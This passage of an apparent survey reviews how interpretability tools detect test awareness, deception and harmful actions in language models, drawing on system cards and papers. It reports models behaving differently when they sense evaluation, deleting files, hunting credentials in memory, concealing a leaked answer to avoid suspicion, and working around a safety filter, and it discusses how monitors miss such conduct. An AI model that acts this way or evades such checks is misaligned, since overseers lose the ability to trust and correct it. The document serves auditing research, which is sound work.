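The researchers changed the model as well as the number of layers, so this doesn't establish that steering must cover several layers to work. AUROC is also a poor way to detect a shift in one direction, because it depends only on the order of a model's scores. If steering made a model equally more inclined to call every transcript a test, that order would stay the same and AUROC wouldn't change. The single-layer result therefore doesn't rule out that steering shifted the models' answers or changed how they treat harmful requests.

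Auditors also can't assume that recognising a test always makes a model safer. Steering Llama towards "evaluation" made it comply with harmful requests more often, and steering it towards "deployment" made it comply less, which is the reverse of what auditors fear. Prompts telling models that a situation was real lowered average compliance by 5.8 points, and prompts telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered it by 4.8 points. In one model, Qwen2-7B, compliance rose by 30.1 points when the prompt called the situation hypothetical.

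An auditor also could not use probe scores to rank models by how much a test distorts their behaviour. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness and found only one significant correlation out of 15: models that were better at identifying test transcripts changed their compliance less when the framing changed (−0.79). Probe accuracy had a correlation of only −0.11 with identifying transcripts. Weaker relationships may exist, because with about 35 models a correlation has to reach roughly ±0.34 to be significant, even before correction for multiple tests. The steering results are partial evidence for an explanation of Llama's behaviour, but for the other models the study mostly supports claims about detection.

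### What a probe reads and what the model says

Heidari and colleagues studied six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, comparing test awareness decoded from activations with test awareness verbalised by the models. They built each probe by averaging the difference in activations across 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then tested whether the probes could separate real conversations from questions in MASK, a benchmark for honesty. AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of every model, but fell below chance at some other layers.

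They then gave each model 1,000 MASK questions, sampled three responses to each, and had a language model score how clearly each response showed awareness of being tested, from 0 to 3. At least 93.9% of every model's responses scored 0. Within a model, the correlation between the probe's score for a question and the score of the responses did not exceed 0.19 at any layer. In four of the six models, a random direction did as well as the probe or better.

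The figure of 0.19 is less damning than it looks, because so few responses mention a test. If we treat the scores as yes or no and a share *p* of responses are "yes", even a perfect predictor can reach a rank correlation of only

√(3*p*(1 − *p*))

For Qwen3-32B, which had the highest correlation, *p* is 5.27% and the ceiling is about 0.39. For Nemotron, *p* is 0.17% and the ceiling is 0.07. The comparison with random directions avoids this problem but still gives little reason to think the probe predicts which responses will mention a test. All the questions came from a benchmark, so the model may have recognised nearly all of them as tests but said so in only a few cases.

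Steering along the probe's direction had a larger effect than these correlations suggest. It raised the average score on the scale from 0 to 3 by up to 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, and some settings produced empty responses. Heidari and colleagues didn't steer the other two models.

This shows that the direction can make some models talk about tests. Since the direction comes partly from prompts that mention an AI evaluator, steering might activate the concept of an evaluator without reproducing what happens when a model recognises a test by itself. The researchers also didn't score the answers for honesty, so the study provides no evidence about safety behaviour. Its results support detection of benchmark prompts, but they explain only what steering can make a model say.

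### Latents that grew while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in training

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the report published with the model, goes further by testing harmful actions. Researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They ran an early snapshot and the final model on the same tests and ranked latents by how much their average activation increased from the first to the second.

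This table gives the ranks of several latents on four sets of scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. A dash means the latent was outside the top ten.

| Latent | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
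| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Colons after field names in JSON, a data format | 6 | – | 4 | 4 |

The honeypot result is the most informative about whether the model recognizes a test, because the researchers measured activations on the prompts alone. On the other sets they included the responses, so a latent's activation could have grown only because the final model wrote about tests more often.

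Growth in activation is a structural measure, and the latents it identified included both plausible signs that the model recognized a test and features related to formatting. The researchers chose the first four latents in the table for steering because of what they seemed to mean. They didn't choose the JSON latent, although it outranked "Fictional content" on three of the four sets. The steering results therefore can't show that growth predicts effect. When Anthropic later compared growth and effect for many latents in Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, it had difficulty finding a clear correlation, and the effect of a given latent often changed during training.

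### Inhibiting the recognition

The researchers inhibited 14 directions one at a time by steering against them at every token. Ten were SAE latents, including the four above. The other four were differences between paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". These are the results when the model had an opportunity to do something harmful:

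| Scenarios | Responses mentioning a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, most effective inhibition | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic honeypots (100) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

All 14 directions reduced how often the model mentioned a test on the honeypots, but many had little or no effect on misaligned actions. Inhibiting ten random latents at the same strength reduced mentions by less and produced no misaligned actions, so it is unlikely that just any intervention of that strength would have caused the 8 to 9% rate of misaligned actions. But this control matched only the SAE latents, because the researchers had not scaled the paired-prompt directions to a standard length. The smallest effects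 are hard to interpret, because an increase from 0 to 1 in 100 could easily be chance.

In one honeypot, the unsteered model declined to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. When the researchers inhibited the direction that distinguishes "testing" from "conversation", the model deleted the files. Anthropic considers this suggestive evidence that the model originally refused partly because it silently recognized the test, but acknowledges that steering may have degraded the model's reasoning.

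In longer conversations with an automated auditor, inhibiting the "Fake or suspicious content" latent increased several kinds of concerning behaviour more than inhibiting random latents did. The model mostly became more willing to go along with harmful instructions. It did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

Because steering shows only what a latent can do, the researchers also checked whether the four latents predicted behaviour without steering. They used 1,000 responses from the early snapshot because the final model produced too few responses that didn't mention a test. Among such responses from the early snapshot, the latents' activations distinguished aligned from misaligned ones only slightly better than chance. The prediction was even weaker when they used the prompts alone.

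Together, the controls, the steering and this weak natural correlation support the partial explanation that something related to recognising a test reduces misaligned actions in some scenarios. They are not enough to clear the model. Anthropic found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that had grown, but said this absence was not conclusive. A latent could produce deception without having grown during the period compared. The results on financial crimes are encouraging, but they show only that these particular inhibitions had no visible effect there.

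### Recognition or suspicion?

*Tim Hua's Shortform* suggests another reason why the "Fake or suspicious content" latent affects refusals. It may respond to something dubious about the user, and later layers may produce a refusal in response, whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. Inhibiting the latent would then make the model more compliant without making it believe the situation is real.

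Anthropic had considered a related possibility, that its directions might mix recognition with ethical behaviour, and thought it unlikely because neither the paired prompts nor the latents' labels referred to good or bad conduct. But Hua's explanation doesn't require a mixture. The latent's direction could be at right angles to the refusal direction and still affect refusal, if a block of neurons in a later layer reads from the first direction and writes to the second.

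Inhibiting the latent on dubious requests from real users, in conversations with no sign of a test, could separate the explanations. A fall in refusals would suggest that suspicion is at least part of the mechanism. Anthropic's results with the "fictional" and "testing" directions make suspicion less likely to be the full explanation, since the prompts used there don't describe suspicious content.

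Hua also questions whether a model that takes a misaligned action under steering would do the same in deployment. Nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would act in deployment, so the test's results can't be checked against that. He recommends steering at several layers, which worked in his own experiments, and looking above all for harmful goals that the model pursues without prompting.

For the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic stopped training on prompts that resembled its honeypot tests. Steering against evaluation awareness still reduced mentions of a test, but it had little effect on misaligned behaviour. Hua tentatively guesses that the new training made the model's good behaviour depend less on thinking it was being tested. He would be more confident in the null result if steering had eliminated mentions of a test altogether. A commenter replied that even this would not be conclusive,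 because steering might suppress the model's tendency to talk about tests while it still silently recognised them.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Sonnet 5

Anthropic used an activation verbaliser, a tool that translates activations into sentences, to look for signs that Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) was aware it was being tested. The researchers applied it at the start of the model's turns in simulated audits, after removing transcripts whose set-up openly mentioned evaluation. They found signs of awareness in 7.6% of turns, and in most of these the model's response did not mention being tested. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous.

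The verbaliser flagged only seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions, or 0.3%. This is a useful check on false alarms, although Anthropic notes that the rate might be higher in real conversations with higher stakes. One flagged audit involved a request to buy weapons-grade uranium on an online black market. A description such as "constructed dialogue" fits that text whether or not the model believes it is being tested.

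A probe built from paired prompts was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so at least one of the two must be a poor measure of whether the model recognises a test. The researchers had no known answers to show which. They were more confident in cases that both tools flagged. Agreement between the tools is a reasonable basis for choosing transcripts to read, but it doesn't give an error rate.

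In the steering test, the researchers steered an early version of the model at all layers, using three directions: awareness of a test, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. As controls, they used contrasts such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Inhibiting the three directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Cooperation with misuse increased the most, while deception increased slightly, with no transcript scoring above 4 out of 10. Even with this steering, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

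These controls are built more like the tested directions than random latents would be, which strengthens the evidence for an explanation. But the direction for behaving differently when observed came from prompts about agents that behave this way, so it may carry information about misconduct as well as recognition of a test. Hua's objection therefore applies more strongly to this direction than to a simple contrast between real and fictional scenarios.

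The card also describes a training episode in which the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify any. According to the verbaliser, about 10% of the tokens carried thoughts about how a grader would judge the model's work, though its text never mentioned grading. No SAE latent for awareness of a grader showed up, and Anthropic suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned one. An auditor who had only the SAE could have concluded that the model wasn't thinking about a grader, and cleared it. The researchers didn't test whether these apparent thoughts affected what the model did, so the thoughts are evidence for detection at most.

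Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic describes the effects on behaviour so far as modest, but a modest effect is not enough to clear the model in a safety audit.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

None of these studies has a record of when the model recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to produce one using a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have the property researchers want to study. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to a response whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. Further training taught the model to keep using the symbol but stop reasoning aloud about tests.

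The symbol's appearance depends at least partly on what the model believes. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of responses when the prompt identified the model as a member of the fictional family. Adding that the interaction was an evaluation raised this to 94.3%, and saying it was not lowered it to zero. On MMLU, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of responses normally and 0.1% when the prompt denied that it was an evaluation.

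The label mainly tracks whether a prompt looks like an exam question. It tends to be absent when the only clue is a request that seems designed to test the model's ethics. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, the label remained rare even when the prompt announced an evaluation.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations before it appeared. They built every method on the original model, so none could learn what the symbol meant. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets. The best readout from the Jacobian Lens, which estimates the words that an activation will promote, reached 0.717. Activation Oracles, which are copies of the model trained to answer questions about activations, reached 0.632. These figures overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers picked the best of many readouts after seeing the scores.

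One probe direction shows the gap between reading and steering especially clearly. It came from the same earlier work as the paired prompts that Heidari and colleagues used. The last column gives its AUROC for predicting the symbol just before the model began to reason:

| Dataset | Symbol rate, unsteered | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards deployment | AUROC as a detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
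| WildChat, real conversations | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% | 0.477 |
| EvalAwareBench, built to study awareness | 11.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% | 0.494 |
| Triggers, built to study awareness | 4.8% | 45.7% | 0.0% | 0.443 |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% | 0.931 |

On the first three datasets, the direction strongly affected the symbol but predicted it no better than guessing. An auditor who discarded it for its poor accuracy would have lost an effective way to change the behaviour. The procedure may explain part of the difference, since the researchers read the direction at one layer and steered at six.

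The probe's high score on BBH is misleading. BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, so the probe could succeed by telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

Steering also had limits. Steering the model towards deployment almost eliminated the symbol on WildChat, but it still appeared in 90.6% of MMLU responses. If steering works the same way in other models, it may fail to remove a model's recognition that it is being tested when the signs of a test are most obvious. An auditor who steered such a model and saw no change in its behaviour could not conclude that its behaviour was independent of the test.

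The experiment covers only one model and one way of training it. The symbol is also itself a kind of statement, so a model that recognises a test but never shows this in its output might be harder to read. The experiment supports an explanation of what drives the symbol, but none of the methods was reliable enough for detection. Activation Oracles serve much the same purpose as Anthropic's activation verbaliser. Their weak results don't show that the verbaliser's figure of 7.6% is wrong, but they are a reason to test the verbaliser in a similar way before relying on it.

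## Auditing for deception, harmful actions and changes made by fine-tuning

Harmful actions give a firmer test of internal measurements than beliefs do, because an auditor can check whether a model deleted a file but cannot directly check whether it believed it was being evaluated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes experiments on an early version of the model that sometimes did damage while coding, by overwriting another developer's work, deleting files without permission, or changing a live database when the user had only asked a question about it.

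The researchers took real coding sessions from inside Anthropic, cut each one off just before the destructive step, and had the model continue from there repeatedly. They then steered it with a large panel of directions. Some were SAE latents, and others came from comparing activations on stories about different emotions or under prompts for different personalities. Three groups had reliable effects:

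| Steering towards | Stopping to think first | Destructive actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" | Less often | More |
| Negative emotions, such as "paranoia" | More often | Fewer |
| Careful traits, such as "perfectionist" | More often | Fewer |

The researchers also measured these directions without steering, comparing the turns just before a destructive command with the turns just before a harmless pause for thought in similar sessions. The positive emotion directions were more active before the destructive commands, and the other two groups were less active. Activity therefore predicted the sign of each group's effect here, but the comparison doesn't show that the most active direction within a group has the largest effect.

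A direction can be mislabelled even when reading and steering agree. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that directions labelled as emotions may instead track the model's situation, such as how few options it has left or whether anyone is watching. They would resemble emotions only because people describe such situations in emotional language. Steering towards either paranoia, an emotion, or perfectionism, a character trait, makes the model more careful, which is easier to explain if both suggest a situation that calls for care. Steering can't separate the two accounts, because steering along a direction that overlaps with the real cause also changes that cause.

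Peiris proposes measuring the emotion directions in two episodes where the model covered up what it had done. Anthropic used SAE latents and text readouts of the model's activations to analyse these episodes, but did not report emotion measurements for them. If the emotion directions stay flat while latents for concealment fire strongly, a monitor that relied on emotion directions would miss this kind of misconduct.

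### When more of a feature means less of the action

In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the credentials to sign it, so it searched the computer for them and finally tried to extract them from a running program's memory. A latent for "unsafe and risky code" was active throughout and peaked when the model suggested tools for copying raw memory.

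Anyone who counted firings would rank this latent high among the suspected causes. Anthropic tested it by steering in both directions at a range of strengths, sampling many continuations at each strength and using a language model to judge whether the search for credentials continued. Steering against the latent reduced the search because the model never considered looking for credentials and worked by ordinary means. Steering towards it also reduced the search, but because the model called the task unsafe and refused. These refusals began at strengths well below those that garbled the output.

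In some other settings, moderate steering towards such a latent made the harmful action more common, and stronger steering then made it rarer. Anthropic's explanation is that the latent carries both the idea of the act and a sense that the act is bad. A little more of it makes the idea more likely to occur to the model, while a lot more triggers refusal. Invented numbers show how the two effects combine:

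| Steering | Considers the act | Refuses, having considered it | Takes the action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Against the latent | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| None | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| Moderately towards it | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| Strongly towards it | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |

Anthropic supports this account by comparing the latent with its emotion directions. The ten emotions most similar to the latent were all negative and agitated, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". Their cosine similarity to the latent was only 0.13, but that is about eight times the typical similarity of two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions (about 0.016).

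Ablation can only lower a latent's activation, so on its own it would have suggested that the "unsafe and risky code" latent causes the credential search, while strong amplification alone would have suggested that the latent prevents it. A gradient might have been close to zero, because if the search becomes rarer in both directions, its frequency peaks somewhere in between, where the slope is zero. An auditor needs to test several strengths in both directions to see the whole pattern.

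Counting how often a latent fires can't show whether it increases or reduces harmful actions. Suppose a latent's only effect is to make the model less likely to take harmful shortcuts, and it fires whenever one is available. Out of 1,000 sessions, 100 contain such a shortcut. The model would take it in 80 of them without the latent, but takes it in only 20 with the latent, so the latent prevents 60 harmful actions. Yet it looks like a strong cause of harm if we only count firings, because it fires in all 20 harmful sessions and in only 80 of the 980 harmless ones, or about 8%.

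People who take heart medicine die of heart disease more often than people who don't, for much the same reason. Restricting the comparison to the 100 tempting sessions doesn't help either, because the latent fires in all of them, which leaves no sessions without it to compare against.

A latent can help detect harmful sessions whatever the sign of its causal effect. For example, a latent that restrains harmful behaviour but fires in 20 harmful sessions and 80 harmless ones still narrows a search from 1,000 sessions to 100. Anthropic used latents this way while training Mythos Preview. Researchers chose latents for a list of concepts that included deception and unsafe behaviour. They recorded each latent's highest activation in sampled transcripts and flagged transcripts above the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed those where the model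 was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and people reviewed the most worrying groups.

Using a latent's highest activation in a transcript suits rare latents, because a single firing in a long transcript counts as much as a hundred. The threshold still produces many false alarms when an auditor monitors many latents. If 50 independent latents each exceed their thresholds in 1% of ordinary transcripts, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would trigger at least one false alarm.

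One flagged transcript came from a faulty training task in which the model was instructed to delete files but had no tool for doing so. The model emptied the files instead, and a latent for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired while the model was considering this. The solution was valid, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding a model for something it represents as wrong could encourage worse behaviour elsewhere. The latent was useful because it led people to the faulty task, regardless of its effect on the model's choice.

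### Latents labelled as deception

An auditor who wants to catch lies might search a dictionary for latents labelled "deception". DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested this on lies they could verify. They adapted a party game in which players belong to secret teams, and gave each model an invented record of the first rounds. The model secretly leads one team, and the other players ask which side it is on. If it tells the truth, it will probably lose. The rules forbid lying, but the next president can pardon anyone who lies.

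All 38 models lied at least once. This is weak evidence of how often they lie, because the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. A model that lied 10% of the time would have a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 trials.

In a public dictionary for a Gemma model, latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Of the latents expected to fire, only "secrecy in interactions" did so reliably. The team then steered Llama-3.3-70B with more than 100 latents related to deception. The model kept claiming to be a Snail when it was secretly the leader of the Slugs, whether the team turned these latents all the way up or all the way down. The steering tool itself worked, since turning down a latent for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

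DeLeeuw and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and the findings don't show that the models have no internal signal for lying. A latent's label comes from the text that makes it fire, and text about deception may have little in common with telling a lie in a game. The banana test is also easier, because steering only has to keep a topic out of the answer, whereas in the deception test it has to change a decision. Steering in the deception test could also have failed because the signal is spread across many latents.

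Suppose each of 100 latents activates, on average, 0.3 standard deviations more strongly during lies than during honest statements. A single latent would rank a random lie above a random honest statement 58% of the time, barely better than guessing. If the latents vary independently, a probe that adds up all 100 does so 98% of the time. Turning off any one latent would barely affect the probe or any part of the model that uses the same sum.

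Probes trained on actual lies have detected lies much better than labelled latents have. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' test on models with hidden goals, for example, the probe detected 94% of the lies. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect an internal signal accompanying a related kind of misconduct, in which a model games the way a task is scored instead of doing the task.

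In another test, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information. The combined activity of unlabelled latents also distinguished responses where the model made the trade from those where it refused. However, the latents that differed most responded to financial transactions, securities regulation, quantity fields in structured data and code for executing trades, so the difference may reflect whether the model traded more than whether it was dishonest.

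Latents for secrecy can also fire when it is unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone. In one session with Mythos Preview, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model left the setting out but provided a way to add it at launch, which it explained in a comment. Latents for evasion and secrecy fired as it wrote the comment, yet a text readout of its activations described the workaround as a legitimate way to meet the request. Anthropic concludes that the latents tracked the model getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

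The evidence is more consistent in one of the two cover-ups. The model had been told not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task, but it ran a search that was too broad and returned the answer anyway. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, latents for cheating and for possessing privileged information fired strongly. The model submitted the leaked figure with a wider margin of error than necessary, reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Latents for avoiding suspicion fired at that point.

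The model's written reasoning confirms what the latents seemed to show, so the latents are credible signs of concealment here. Anthropic doesn't report steering in either cover-up, so we can't tell from these episodes whether the latents helped cause the concealment.

### What a crosscoder counts as new

Many behaviours that worry auditors first appear during fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further. An auditor with access to the model from before and after fine-tuning can look for what changed. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic describes doing this by manually reading the SAE latents whose activations rose or fell most between stages of training. Latents for factual accuracy rose on honesty tests, and latents for science-fiction AIs fell on tests that tempt the model to misbehave. The researchers saw nothing particularly worrying, but they don't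 report steering with any of these latents, and in Mythos Preview, how much a latent's activation grew was a poor guide to its effect.

A crosscoder is a more systematic tool for this comparison. It is a dictionary trained on both models at once. Each latent has a single activation *a* on each token, but two directions, *b* for the base model and *c* for the fine-tuned chat model:

base model's state ≈ *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …

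chat model's state ≈ *a*₁*c*₁ + *a*₂*c*₂ + …

If *b* has a length of zero, the latent contributes nothing to the base model's state, and researchers had taken this as a sign that fine-tuning introduced the concept. They measured it with the relative size of the two directions:

score = ½ × (1 + (‖*c*‖ − ‖*b*‖) / max(‖*c*‖, ‖*b*‖))

The score is 1 if the latent exists only in the chat model, 0 if it exists only in the base model and ½ if its directions in the two models are equally long. The usual cut-off for a "chat-only" latent is 0.9, where the base direction *b* is a fifth as long as the chat direction *c*. Like activation frequency, the score can be computed without intervening on the model.

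Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two ways in which training can produce a high score for a concept that the base model already has. Both come from the penalty that keeps the number of active latents low, which for each latent is

penalty = *a* × (‖*b*‖ + ‖*c*‖)

They call the first problem complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the latent's activation is 1. For each model, training chooses a length that minimises

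(strength − length)² + 0.6 × length

The best length is the strength minus 0.3, or zero if that would be negative. This gives 0.7 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The score is therefore 1, although the base model has the concept at almost a third of the chat model's strength. The missing 0.3 becomes part of the crosscoder's error for the base model.

The second problem is latent decoupling. If both models have a concept at strength 1, the crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent, for a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. It can also use two latents, one only in the base model and one only in the chat model, for the same penalty. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and an auditor who sees the two-latent version will count an old concept as a new one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

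A crosscoder that uses BatchTopK avoids much of this. It has no penalty on size, so nothing pushes a short direction to zero, and it limits how many latents can be active, which discourages using two for one concept. BatchTopK isn't better for every purpose, since it recovered almost none of the true features in one of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial tests.

To check a supposedly new latent, Minder and colleagues find the scaling factor that makes its contribution to the chat model best fit the base model's activations, then the factor that best fits the chat model's activations, and divide the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.3. They then repeat the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error to find which of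 the two problems is responsible.

Both designs were tested on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents from the crosscoder with the penalty failed the check, while most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

### Whether new latents carry new behaviour

Even a latent that is truly specific to the chat model might not affect what the model writes. Minder and colleagues tested this with a hybrid of the base and chat models. They took the base model's state at the middle layer, added the contributions of chosen latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured the KL divergence between the hybrid's predictions and the chat model's. If the latents cause the new behaviour, adding them should reduce this divergence.

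They ranked the 3,176 latents by the size score and compared the top half with the bottom half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap near the start of the response, where the two models differ most, while the bottom half closed 6%. In the crosscoder with the penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom half and sometimes did worse. When they ranked that crosscoder's latents by the ratio check instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's.

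Whether the size of a latent's two directions predicts its causal effect therefore depends on how the researchers trained the dictionary. The hybrid test revealed this dependence, and an auditor could run it on any pair of models with the same architecture. The test shows that a large set of latents is sufficient for part of the new behaviour, but not that any of them is necessary.

About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the special tokens that mark where one speaker's turn ends and the next begins. Using the chat model's states at those tokens and the base model's states everywhere else closed the gap as well as the top half of the latents did, or slightly better. An auditor who looked only for latents with alarming labels would probably skip the ones that fire on these tokens.

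The test also measures what the crosscoder missed. Adding every latent closed 78% of the gap near the start of a response but only 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, adding the chat model's error term, which the crosscoder cannot explain, closed slightly more of the gap than adding the latents did. An auditor could therefore inspect every new latent, find nothing wrong, and still miss at least half of what fine-tuning changed.

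A high score could mean that a concept is new or that an old concept appears in new places. Suppose the base model represents deception when it reads spy novels, and fine-tuning makes the chat model also represent it when a user asks for help with code. Only the chat model represents deception on the coding requests, so the crosscoder may give it a chat-only latent. An old concept in a new place could be as important to an audit as a new concept.

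Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with the version from before post-training and found that cheating on tasks and acting beyond instructions had increased most, while deception and destructive actions had become slightly less common. The researchers struggled to trace these changes to particular latents, but in some cases they found the cause by searching the training data for key phrases or commands from the unwanted behaviour.

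### Turning activations into text

The text readouts of Mythos Preview came from one half of a natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in full. The autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbaliser, takes an activation vector and generates a few paragraphs about it. The second produces an approximation of the vector from those paragraphs alone. The researchers train both copies together to make the approximation as close as possible. Anthropic explains that researchers can't check a description directly because nobody knows what the activation encodes, so they count a description as good if the second copy can rebuild the activation from it.

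This is a reconstruction score like the ones used for SAEs, and it has similar weaknesses. The autoencoders explained 60 to 80% of the variance, and the unexplained remainder could contain something important. A high score also doesn't require the text to be true. The two copies could in principle develop a code that only they can read, which the researchers prevent by first training them on ordinary summaries and then penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style.

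The readouts contain false details. For example, a readout for a passage about a historical dynasty might mention a king who never appears in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated across several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. An auditor should therefore treat a single striking sentence in a readout as a lead to investigate.

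The researchers also tested whether the model uses what the readouts describe. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose second line normally ends in "rabbit", and the readout mentioned rabbits before the line began. The researchers rewrote the readout to be about a mouse, had the second copy turn both versions into vectors, and steered the model with the difference. The model changed its rhyme to fit about half the time. The readout had therefore identified a plan that affected the output, although the steering didn't replace that plan cleanly and sometimes produced muddled lines.

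A readout can also point to a cause in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the model answered a prompt that mentioned vodka in Russian, and it still did so when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The readouts suggested that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to training examples with prompts translated into English but responses left in their original language. Finding these examples supports the explanation, and retraining without them would test it.

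The researchers tested whether readouts help with a whole investigation by giving them to an AI agent that had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. The model's developers had trained it to do whatever it predicted automated graders would reward, so the right answer was known. Agents with readouts found the root cause more often than agents with other tools. Without access to the training data, agents with readouts could still succeed, but agents that used SAE latents or could only talk to the model failed. In an earlier version of this exercise, SAEs had mostly helped people search the training data for incriminating passages.

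The benchmark scores auditing tools on whether the final diagnosis is correct, which is a better test than whether their descriptions sound plausible. But it uses a single model with a deliberately planted flaw, so success doesn't give an error rate for a model whose flaws are unknown.

Anthropic has moved more of its interpretability work towards uses of this kind. Lindsey explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems this way than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigations of real incidents also increasingly depend on knowing what a model was representing when it acted. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar shift towards practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for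 Interpretability*.

Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
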